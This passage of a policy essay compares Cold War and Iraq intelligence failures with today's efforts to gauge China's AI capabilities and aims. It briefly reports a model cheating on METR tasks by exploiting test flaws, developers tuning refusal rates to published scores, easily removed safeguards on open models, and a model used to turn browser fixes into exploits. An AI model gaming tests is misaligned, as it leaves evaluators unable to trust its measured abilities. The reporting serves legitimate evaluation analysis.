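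Team B's own assumptions were no easier to test. Its organizers had deliberately chosen members "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The team described the Soviet commitment to global hegemony as undeviating and explained past Soviet caution as a realistic response to weakness. A patient aggressor might well behave this way, but so would a state that was simply cautious. The team did not count this caution as evidence against Soviet hostility, but it did count recent risk-taking in the Middle East and Angola as evidence of hostility and a sign of what was coming. In its paper on anti-submarine warfare, the team found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that they might already have deployed one unseen.

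In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the findings on Soviet objectives. It also found that the two technical teams had contributed constructively and that Team B had raised some valid technical points. The committee recommended more criticism from outside panels with a wider range of views, but declined to say whose picture of the Soviet Union was correct. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

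Later evidence mostly contradicted Team B. The team expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official who studied the exercise. A 1989 CIA review found that the agencies' own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had also overstated how fast Moscow would modernize its strategic forces, even though Team B had accused the agencies' officials of complacency. After interviewing former Soviet officials, John Hines and colleagues concluded in *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995) that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much the fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. The historian Raymond Garthoff wrote that virtually all of Team B's criticisms "proved to be wrong" (quoted in the online encyclopedia article *Team B*).

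The team still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing errors that persist in American assessments of adversaries, including mirror-imaging and examining each weapon in isolation. Their point about method is fair, but it does not justify the team's estimate, because an analyst who accepts that Soviet leaders did not think like Americans still needs evidence of what they did think.

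### The Soviet biological program after the ban

Mirror-imaging did more damage where the agencies could see less. In a 1957 estimate reprinted in the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, they wrote that they knew "relatively little" about the Soviet biological weapons program. They were almost certain that the Soviets were researching such weapons, but otherwise relied on "a general appreciation of Soviet capabilities," from which they judged that the Soviet Union could be ready to spread disease agents by 1960.

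President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in 1969, partly because his advisers thought the United States did not need germ weapons when it had nuclear ones. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened for signature the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. The treaty has no inspection system. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Signing the treaty was therefore weak evidence that a state intended to comply.

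The Soviet Union then expanded its program. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organization that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and gave it secret military work. American satellites photographed some of the plants, but vaccine and anthrax factories need similar equipment, and a building full of fermenters, like a data center, looks much the same from above whatever its purpose.

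An accident gave outsiders their best early clue to the Soviet biological weapons program. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. American officials suspected a leak, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA consulted, found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson led a team to the city to investigate, and in 1994 the team reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

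The people who distrusted the Soviet Union most were right that it was cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Reagan administration formally accused it of doing so in 1984. But even they did not know how large the program was. Western governments began to learn this only in 1989, 17 years after the treaty was signed, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. One likely reason for the delay is that American officials had concluded that germ weapons were of little military use and found it hard to believe that another nuclear power would spend so much on them. Team B's charge of mirror-imaging led it astray on nuclear forces but fits this case well.

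Soviet officials wrongly believed that the United States had kept a secret biological weapons program after renouncing such weapons. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had been sure of it. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the former American sites and found no active program. The American renunciation had been sincere, but Soviet officials assumed that any rival would cheat and took it for a cover story.

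### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

American intelligence agencies had good reason to fear underestimating Iraq again. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Saddam Hussein's nuclear program was much more advanced than the agencies had thought. Until 1995, Iraq denied having had an offensive biological weapons program. United Nations inspectors destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons but could not account for everything Iraq had made or imported, and they left the country in December 1998.

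Over the next four years the agencies had satellite photographs of rebuilt factories that could serve civilian or military purposes, records of Iraq's attempts to buy aluminum tubes, and stories from defectors and other informants. One informant, an Iraqi in Germany code-named Curveball, fabricated most of the evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories.

In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, U.S. intelligence agencies stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons." They put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons and thought Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade unless it was stopped. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program. The Energy Department's experts correctly judged that the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for ordinary rockets.

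Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. They found some empty chemical warheads and missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stocks of banned weapons and no active program. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991. It found no biological stocks either. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to restart the programs once sanctions ended, and that he had kept his enemies unsure of what weapons Iraq had, partly to deter Iran.

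In 2005, the Silberman-Robb presidential commission found that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It said analysts had come close to demanding proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee had reported in 2004 that analysts built new assessments on old ones without carrying the old uncertainties forward. In Britain, Lord Butler's inquiry warned the same year that worst-case estimates can become the prevailing wisdom once they lose their caveats.

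Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have reversed their conclusion. Iraq had hidden weapons before, had obstructed inspectors for years, and had put up with sanctions that it could apparently have ended by being open, so a guilty explanation seemed more likely than an innocent one. He is probably right about October 2002, but his defense is weaker for March 2003, by which time inspectors had visited hundreds of sites, some on the basis of American intelligence, and found almost nothing.

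### Why weak evidence leaves the decision to prior beliefs

An example with invented numbers shows how beliefs about a rival's intentions can determine an estimate of its hidden capability. Suppose a hostile state has a 0.5 probability of running a secret program and a peaceful state has a 0.2 probability, because even a peaceful state may want insurance. A hawk puts the probability that the rival is hostile at 0.8, and a dove puts it at 0.2.

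Before either has seen any evidence, the hawk puts the probability that the program exists at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the dove puts it at 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26. A satellite then photographs a building that is 1.5 times as likely to be there if the program exists as if it doesn't. The hawk's odds rise from 44:56 to 66:56, a probability of 0.54. The dove's rise from 26:74 to 39:74, a probability of 0.35.

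| What they learn | Hawk's estimate that the program exists | Dove's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Evidence 1.5 times likelier if it exists | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Evidence 20 times likelier if it exists | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| A search that would find 30 percent of such programs finds nothing | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| A search that would find 95 percent of them finds nothing | 0.04 | 0.02 |

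After seeing the same photograph, which is weak evidence, the hawk can report that the program probably exists and the dove that it probably doesn't, without either making a mistake. Their estimates remain about as far apart as before. Evidence that is 20 times likelier if the program exists than if it doesn't, such as documents from an insider, makes their estimates nearly the same. So does a thorough search that finds nothing. After a poor search that finds nothing, however, the hawk's estimate is still higher than the dove's was before the search.

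In 1960, U-2 flights had covered too little of the Soviet Union for photographs without missiles to be strong evidence that few existed, and American projections of the Soviet missile force for 1963 ranged from 200 to 700. A year later, satellites had covered more than half the areas where missiles were likely to be, and most of the U.S. intelligence agencies agreed on an estimate.

People can also disagree about how good a search was. A hawk who thinks hostile states hide things well will expect inspectors to find few of their programs. He may then put a search in the second-to-last row of the table when an impartial expert would put it in the bottom row. Air Force officers did this with missing launch sites, and American officials did it with the inspections in Iraq. A hawk who lowers his opinion of the search each time it finds nothing can keep believing in the program indefinitely.

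The photograph should raise the hawk's estimate that the rival is hostile only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82. But if his analysts write that the program "probably" exists, a minister who shares the hawk's views and takes the program's existence as fact will raise the estimate to 0.91. Analysts can prevent this by reporting the strength of the new evidence separately from their conclusion.

### Where the cases do not fit

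The divide between hawks and doves only partly explains how states assessed Iraq's weapons programs. Nearly everyone suspected that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons because of its record of concealment. French and German intelligence services shared this suspicion even though their governments opposed the war. Hawks and doves disagreed mainly about what to do. The agencies were also roughly right about Saddam's aims, since he did hope to rebuild his programs one day, but they wrongly inferred from that hope that he already had the weapons.

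Budget interests may explain some of the overestimates of Soviet missiles. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA volume for the fiftieth anniversary of the missile gap, that the highest figures came from the Air Force, which stood to gain the most funding from a large Soviet force, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. Historians can't easily tell how far a general's estimate reflected his budget and how far it reflected his sincere beliefs. But the CIA and the State Department also overestimated the Soviet force, although they had no missiles to buy.

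The agencies were less mistaken about Soviet ambitions than the size of their error suggests. Even in September 1961 they thought Moscow wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. They wrongly expected the Soviets to deploy their clumsy first missile in large numbers, but Moscow had chosen to wait for the next one. Later in the 1960s the agencies underestimated the Soviet missile force. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, they failed to recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force. They may have overcorrected for the missile gap, much as they may have overcorrected in 2002 for underestimating Iraq before 1991.

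Evidence can also be false, and false evidence does more harm when it seems strong. At a Moscow air display in 1955, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers thought they saw at least 20. Allowing for aircraft under repair, American analysts inferred that there might be 40. They overestimated Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957. Anyone who trusted the count would have been equally wrong, whether hawk or dove.

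Team B fits least well, because both sides had much the same evidence on existing weapons but disagreed about what they were for and what would follow, which no satellite could have settled. The Soviet biological program also fits poorly, but for a different reason. The calculation covers only whether a program exists. By 1984 the American government correctly believed that this one did, but it still had little idea that tens of thousands of people were involved.

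All four cases are also famous because something went wrong or caused a scandal, so they can't show how often agencies misjudge hidden programs. American and British intelligence officers had uncovered much of Libya's secret nuclear purchasing before Muammar Gaddafi agreed in 2003 to give up the program. They had penetrated the network selling him the equipment, so they did not have to rely on their opinion of him.

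## How much of a rival's AI capability can be observed

American analysts can test many of China's strongest AI models themselves, because Chinese companies release them as open weights, meaning that anyone can download a model's parameters and run it. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. But companies choose which models to release. Intelligence agencies tend to judge a rival by what they can count, so a government needs to know how much of the rival's AI program that covers.

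### What outsiders can see

| Evidence | What an outsider can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Released models and their scores | What the developer can do at least | Stronger models still inside the company |
| Open weights | The model's size, design and behavior | The training data and most training methods |
| Chips and data-center power | An upper limit on computing | How the owner divides it between customers and research |
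| Papers, patents and procurement notices | Methods the developer is willing to share, and some military buyers | Classified work, and how far the army relies on what it buys |
| Company claims about AI doing research | What the company wants others to believe | What it counted, and whether the claim is true |

Open weights let a tester examine a model without the developer's help. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, ran models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on local machines and asked them 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. According to Remler, the original R1 model reproduced 9.3 percent of the Communist Party's talking points when answering in Chinese, and an update released four months later reproduced 25.7 percent. CAISI did not use DeepSeek's app, so the difference had to come from the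 weights.

Test results also depend on who runs the test. Remler notes that models with better supporting software score higher on identical tasks, so a developer may get better performance from its own model than a foreign laboratory can.

Outsiders can also estimate a rival's computing power. The largest data centers use hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and satellites can photograph their substations and cooling equipment. Remler cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that American computing capacity would be more than ten times China's if China could not import advanced chips.

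It is much harder to see how a company uses its chips. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, says it is "pushing every chip to its limit just to serve inference," which means answering customers' requests. Another company with the same number of chips could turn customers away and train new models instead. Its buildings would look the same from above and might use about as much power.

Analysts can sometimes estimate how much computing went into a model, and Chinese companies reveal more about this than American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, took about 10 trillion trillion operations, and labels the record "likely." Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5, whose weights are secret, is nearly seven times as high, but Epoch labels it "speculative." An analyst in Beijing would therefore have less information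 for estimating the computing behind a rival's models than one in Washington.

Documents show some of what the Chinese military does with AI. According to Remler, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analyzed procurement records and found that the military is increasingly using models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that some units have begun applying them to intelligence work. Beihang University, a research partner of the Chinese military, has filed patents for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions. Leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with military and intelligence clients, described a DeepSeek-powered system for influencing opinion in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

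Training methods are mostly hidden, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reported that competitors used outputs from the three companies' models to train their own, a practice called adversarial distillation. The competitors they have named include DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Remler thinks distillation lets Chinese developers close gaps without the computing they would otherwise need. If he is right, China's short lag behind the United States shows that its companies can follow quickly, but it is weak evidence that they could take the lead.

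### How far China's released models lag

Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its researchers used the index to measure how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the world's best model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, they found the latest date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. They recalculated the index many times from resampled scores and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher at least 5 percent of the time. By this measure, the lag averaged four months. It rose to six months when they required the open-weight model's main score to be higher.

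For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, which was eight months older, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older, scored 153.5. But the uncertainty range for Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it may have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch also found that open models trailed by an average of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same data can therefore support a lag of four, six or eight months, depending on how an analyst defines it.

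Epoch compares open models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. This probably makes little difference for released models, since Chinese companies made the leading open ones in early 2026. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored lower than the open Kimi K2.6.

The choice of tests probably matters more. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch thinks the makers of open models may do this more aggressively than others. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot practice on, and finds that the public tests understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction to Epoch's estimate would turn four months into nearly eight. But the private tests may exaggerate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may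 run them badly.

Even a precise lag measures only the past. Using a different index, the online analyst yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. That lag measures how long ago American companies reached China's present level, not how long Chinese companies will need to reach 60.

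Governments have concentrated on hacking, where a small lag could matter most. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On longer exercises in simulated networks, its performance was closer to that of Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI also warned that users can easily remove the safeguards on open models, which leaves defenders less time to prepare.

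CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch's running list of findings.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
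|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, many tests | 4, or 6 on a stricter definition |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier closed models, one general index | 3.4 |
| Remler, June 2026 | Chinese systems and the American frontier over two years | 3 to 12 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and earlier closed models, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 |

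The estimates agree fairly well, but they mostly use the same kind of evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. They compare models that outsiders can use, while a government needs to compare the best models each side has, released or not. An analyst would have to take the estimated American lead in public models, add the lead that American companies' internal models have over their public ones, and subtract the corresponding lead for Chinese companies.

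Suppose the best public Chinese models are five months behind the best public American ones. If American companies' internal models are four months ahead of their public ones and Chinese companies' are one month ahead, the real lag is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 months. If American companies' internal models are one month ahead of their public ones and Chinese companies' are six months ahead, the real lag is 5 + 1 − 6 = 0 months. These numbers are invented, and no outsider knows the real ones.

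The real lag is probably longer than the public one. Epoch warns that its estimate may understate the gap because the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Chinese companies that need customers and investors have more reason to show their best work. In early 2026 Tang Jie, a cofounder of Zhipu, said that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening." The remark is some evidence because it did not flatter his company, which was courting investors. But a company short of chips also has reason to complain about the shortage, and Tang could not know what other Chinese companies were keeping private.

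### What the developers themselves cannot measure

Even with a spy inside a leading AI company, a state would not get one reliable number for what the company's models can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated.

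METR's June figures for the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task it can complete, depend on how the tester counts runs in which the model cheated. Cheating means roughly that the model exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. A tester can count such a run as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. Each choice is defensible, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work but might have been able to do it honestly. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, while the American projections made in 1960 for the Soviet missile force differed by a factor of 3.5. METR called its figures not robust, and had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

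Companies find it at least as hard to measure how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models for the ratings. If those models overrate work like their own, the figure is too high, and the size of the error could change whenever Anthropic replaces the rating model. A rise in the figure could then come from the new rating model rather than from Claude leading more of the work.

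In March 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax claimed that its M2.7 model had handled 30 to 50 percent of its own development workflow. That percentage is higher than Anthropic's, but it doesn't show that MiniMax had automated more of its research, because each company chose its own definition of the work. MiniMax had also recently sold shares to the public and had a reason to sound advanced. A government can't infer much about either country's progress from such figures until someone applies the same definition to both.

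Outsiders sometimes get better evidence about an unreleased model when its developer publishes its output. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by such a model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The same model was behind a claim OpenAI had made a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts include proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a mathematician in Beijing can check them without trusting OpenAI. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

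The release shows that a model's public record can lag far behind its abilities. Anyone ranking companies by their released models would have had no score for this one, just as Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's unreleased AI Co-Mathematician without an index score. Even the checked proofs set only a minimum for the model's ability. They don't show how many attempts failed, how much computing the successful ones took, or whether the model is as good at finding security flaws as it is at mathematics. OpenAI also chose when to publish, and a company that preferred to hide its progress could have withheld all 722 manuscripts.

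### What American agencies have published, and what they lack

In its unclassified Annual Threat Assessment, published in March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and writes that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. In the section on AI, the agencies mention China's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, and they stress the importance of advanced chips. They do not estimate how far behind China is or discuss models that Chinese companies may be holding back.

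The same agencies are much more specific about missiles. They count more than 3,000 that could threaten the American homeland and project more than 16,000 by 2035. The only date they give for Chinese AI is for one of Beijing's goals. This is the opposite of the pattern Yarhi-Milo found in Cold War estimates, where the agencies described Soviet forces in detail and inferred Soviet aims from them. Today's agencies may still have an estimate of Chinese AI, since they offer policymakers more information in classified settings, but the public and most congressional staff have to rely on think tanks and research institutes for one.

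The agencies acknowledge a similar problem with weapons of mass destruction, writing that technologies with both civilian and military uses make it harder to detect new weapons or follow their development. The same point applies to AI models, though the agencies do not make it.

US intelligence agencies' public account of China's AI has also become less specific in one respect. In 2025, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the agencies judged that China's military probably planned to use large language models to produce fake news, impersonate people and support attack networks. The AI section of their 2026 report contains no such judgment about the Chinese military. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the agencies increasingly describe AI in strategic as well as technical terms, and that they left out disinformation.

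Remler thinks the United States lacks the means to do much better. When he wrote in June 2026, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after its analysts had finished it. CAISI tested Chinese models irregularly and on a modest budget. He recommends that the department publish an assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, and that Congress give CAISI $10–20 million a year for the work. He also wants the Energy Department to run a classified testing program at the national laboratories, because public tests can't show how a model performs in military planning, autonomous hacking or biological weapons design.

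He also complained that Western researchers had neglected Chinese models and that AISI had never mentioned one in its publications. That complaint was out of date within weeks, when AISI published its July study. His point about biology is harder to dismiss, since he found that the most rigorous studies of how AI might help someone make a biological weapon consistently left out Chinese models.

More testing would close some of these gaps, but only for models that outsiders can obtain. A laboratory with a 72-hour deadline would learn about a Chinese model three days after its release, which could be months after its developer first used it. The classified program would have the same limit unless spies supplied it with unreleased models.

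Remler's other main proposal is that governments should ask what Chinese systems can do, rather than how far they trail American ones. If a model can run a hacking campaign by itself, the campaign can do harm even if American models are stronger. An October 2026 entry on Epoch's list supports him. Researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could try the same, regardless of what models Anthropic or OpenAI had.

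Remler's approach suits a government deciding what to defend against this year. It is less useful to one worried that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage, because that depends on how the two sides compare. A government with both concerns needs to use Remler's approach and also measure its own capabilities against the rival's.

### What an agency that counts things would count

An agency that preferred countable evidence would probably track a rival's advanced chips, the power capacity of its data centers, the scores and release dates of its models, its published papers, and its military contracts. These are reasonable things to track, since chips and power change slowly and a company can't hide a shortage of them indefinitely. If Chinese developers have a tenth of the computing power of American ones, that limits how many experiments they can run, however clever their methods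 are.

Developers can, however, change the scores once they know who is watching. Remler reports that across successive releases, Tencent's Hunyuan models went from refusing 98 percent of harmful biological questions to refusing 6 percent, and ByteDance's Doubao models went from 96 percent to 7. Refusal rates recovered only after public tests exposed the problem, which suggests to him that developers adjust their models to match published scores. The Soviets apparently misled observers in a similar way with their bombers at the 1955 air display. An agency can reduce this problem by keeping its own tests secret and changing them often.

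The most serious thing such an agency would miss is hidden research acceleration, in which a rival uses AI to speed up its AI research without outsiders seeing it. Suppose a rival's best internal model is five months behind the best American one, and the rival holds each model for four months before releasing it. Analysts who compare the rival's newest release with the best American model will estimate a lag of nine months. Now suppose the rival's AI begins to help with its research, and the rival progresses one and a half times as fast as the Americans. It gains half a month every month, so it catches up after ten months. The newest model outsiders can test is then four months old and appears to be six months behind. The analysts report that the gap has narrowed from nine months to six, when it has actually closed.

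If a rival were using AI to speed up its AI research, counting its chips would not reveal the speed-up, because it might be using the same chips as before. A chip count could still help analysts judge whether such a speed-up was plausible, since the rival would need computing power both for its experiments and for the AI assisting with them. Analysts also would not see what the rival was doing with a model it had not released. Counting its research papers might even mislead them, because a company that suddenly had something worth hiding would probably publish less and so look weaker.

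Thorough testing should bring hawks and doves to nearly the same estimate of what a rival's released models can do. But it would reveal almost nothing about the models the rival keeps secret, so estimates of those would still depend mostly on prior beliefs. Better evidence would have to come from the companies' records or from people inside them, just as insiders provided better evidence about the Soviet biological program.

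## How the United States and China read each other's stated AI aims

Estimates of a rival's private models depend partly on what outsiders think the rival wants. The United States and China both publish their aims for AI. These plans consist mostly of non-binding statements that are easy to make, but officials in each country still study the other's plans and disagree among themselves about what they mean.

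### What each government says it wants

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. In it, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The administration argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It proposed exporting American AI to allies, enforcing chip controls more strictly and countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

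Officials have talked the same way since. *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?*, a June 2026 Brookings podcast, opens with clips of two cabinet members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China trails substantially and that the United States wants to keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." In May, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said he did not think there would be AI talks with China if China were ahead. He expected to write American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world."

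At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States was proud to be "the world leader in superintelligence," according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But the White House now uses that word for AI in general, so his remark doesn't show that the government has set out to build AI that far exceeds human ability. A Chinese analyst who took the word in its older sense could mistakenly conclude that Trump had stated that goal.

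China has published its AI aims in several documents. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, called for China by 2030 to reach a world-leading level in AI overall and become the world's *zhuyao* center of AI innovation. *Zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major," so the translation affects whether English readers think China planned to be first or among the first.

In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI across research, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan's target is for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

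China published an AI governance action plan in Shanghai three days after the American strategy came out, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new world organization for AI cooperation. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun restated the position, saying China wanted a fair system of global AI governance with the United Nations at its center, according to *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a Japanese-language report from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The proposal reveals little about whether the government making it is peaceful or hostile. A peaceful government could want such a system for its own sake, while a hostile one that was behind in AI might want it because UN rules would also bind the leading country.

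### Two American readings of China

Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks Beijing mainly wants to put AI to practical use. In a podcast, he describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled," meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously but are not fixed on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any mental work a person can. He says they want AI in factories, hospitals, schools, drug research and government offices, much as they earlier wanted computers and the internet there. Some founders of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI, but he does not think it is their overriding goal.

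Gregory Kulacki, who works on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reaches a similar conclusion in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025). He relies on an unnamed Chinese AI expert at a meeting in Tokyo, who described hundreds of small and medium-sized companies competing to sell products with immediate uses, with robotics getting particular attention. The expert said there was some Chinese interest in AGI, but that it drove neither Communist Party policy nor most investment.

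Chan and Kulacki both look at conduct, meaning what companies build and sell and where local governments put money. This is better evidence than a speech, because Beijing could not easily get hundreds of firms to fake an interest in customers. But it shows what most of the industry does, while a race to superintelligence would need only a few laboratories and the government's backing. Kulacki writes that the big Chinese companies are also pursuing AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the final goal.

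R. David Edelman of MIT, the other guest on the podcast, says that "the U.S. labs are chasing the prize" while the Chinese government, working with China's labs, is chasing the application. This comparison is also lopsided because it sets American companies against the Chinese government. The two governments' plans look more alike, since the American strategy of 2025 also says that large organizations adopt AI too slowly and proposes ways to speed them up.

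The American intelligence agencies judged in their 2026 threat assessment that China aims to displace the United States as AI leader by 2030. The date matches the one in the State Council's 2017 plan. That plan deserves more weight than a diplomat's assurance, because Beijing wrote it for the ministries and provinces that had to carry it out. In the 1930s, Vansittart gave weight to what German leaders told Germans for the same reason. Even so, "displace" is the agencies' own word. A state can want to lead in a technology without planning to harm the current leader. If wanting to lead proved bad intentions, Trump's phrase about unchallenged dominance would prove that the United States has them too.

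Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, infers China's intentions from the size of the capability gap. According to VOA, he told a panel that the United States has the advantage but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. This inference would hold whatever Chinese plans contain, even if Beijing had never set a date. Like Mearsheimer's theory, it has the weakness that a government that believes it could catch up may still prefer to spend its money on hospitals and factories.

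Some of the disagreement is about what "race" means. Edelman, like Chan, dislikes the word, but he thinks competition is "more baked into the dynamic in China," whereas American officials use it more to justify policies they already want. He also thinks national power comes from spreading AI widely, and he compares China's cheap open models with its earlier success in 5G networks. American companies tell him privately that they are uneasy about running Chinese models but do so because they cost about 5 percent as much as American ones. If he is right, China's pursuit of applications could also displace the United States, and Chan's evidence would be accurate but give Washington little comfort.

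China's limited access to chips makes the evidence harder to interpret. Chan says American export controls are slowing Chinese laboratories and making it harder for them to train the largest models. A Chinese government that wanted superintelligence but lacked the chips might concentrate on applications instead. It would be what Yarhi-Milo calls an opportunistic state, which looks like a contented one until an opportunity arises.

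Export controls may well keep China from catching up in AI, but they also make its preferences harder to discover. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that Beijing is content with AI applications and that it would race if it could. To use invented numbers, a contented government would focus on applications with probability 0.9, and a would-be racer short of chips might do so with probability 0.7. Seeing that focus then raises the probability that Beijing is content only from 0.5 to 0.56 (0.9 ÷ 1.6). If China could buy all the chips it wanted, a would-be racer might focus on applications with probability only 0.2, and the same observation would raise the probability that Beijing is content to 0.82 (0.9 ÷ 1.1).

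### How Chinese officials and scholars read American aims

Chinese commentators usually start with export controls and contrast them with American officials' statements. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (November 12, 2026), an editorial in the state-run China Daily, accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. It asked the United States not to politicize technology or organize rival camps.

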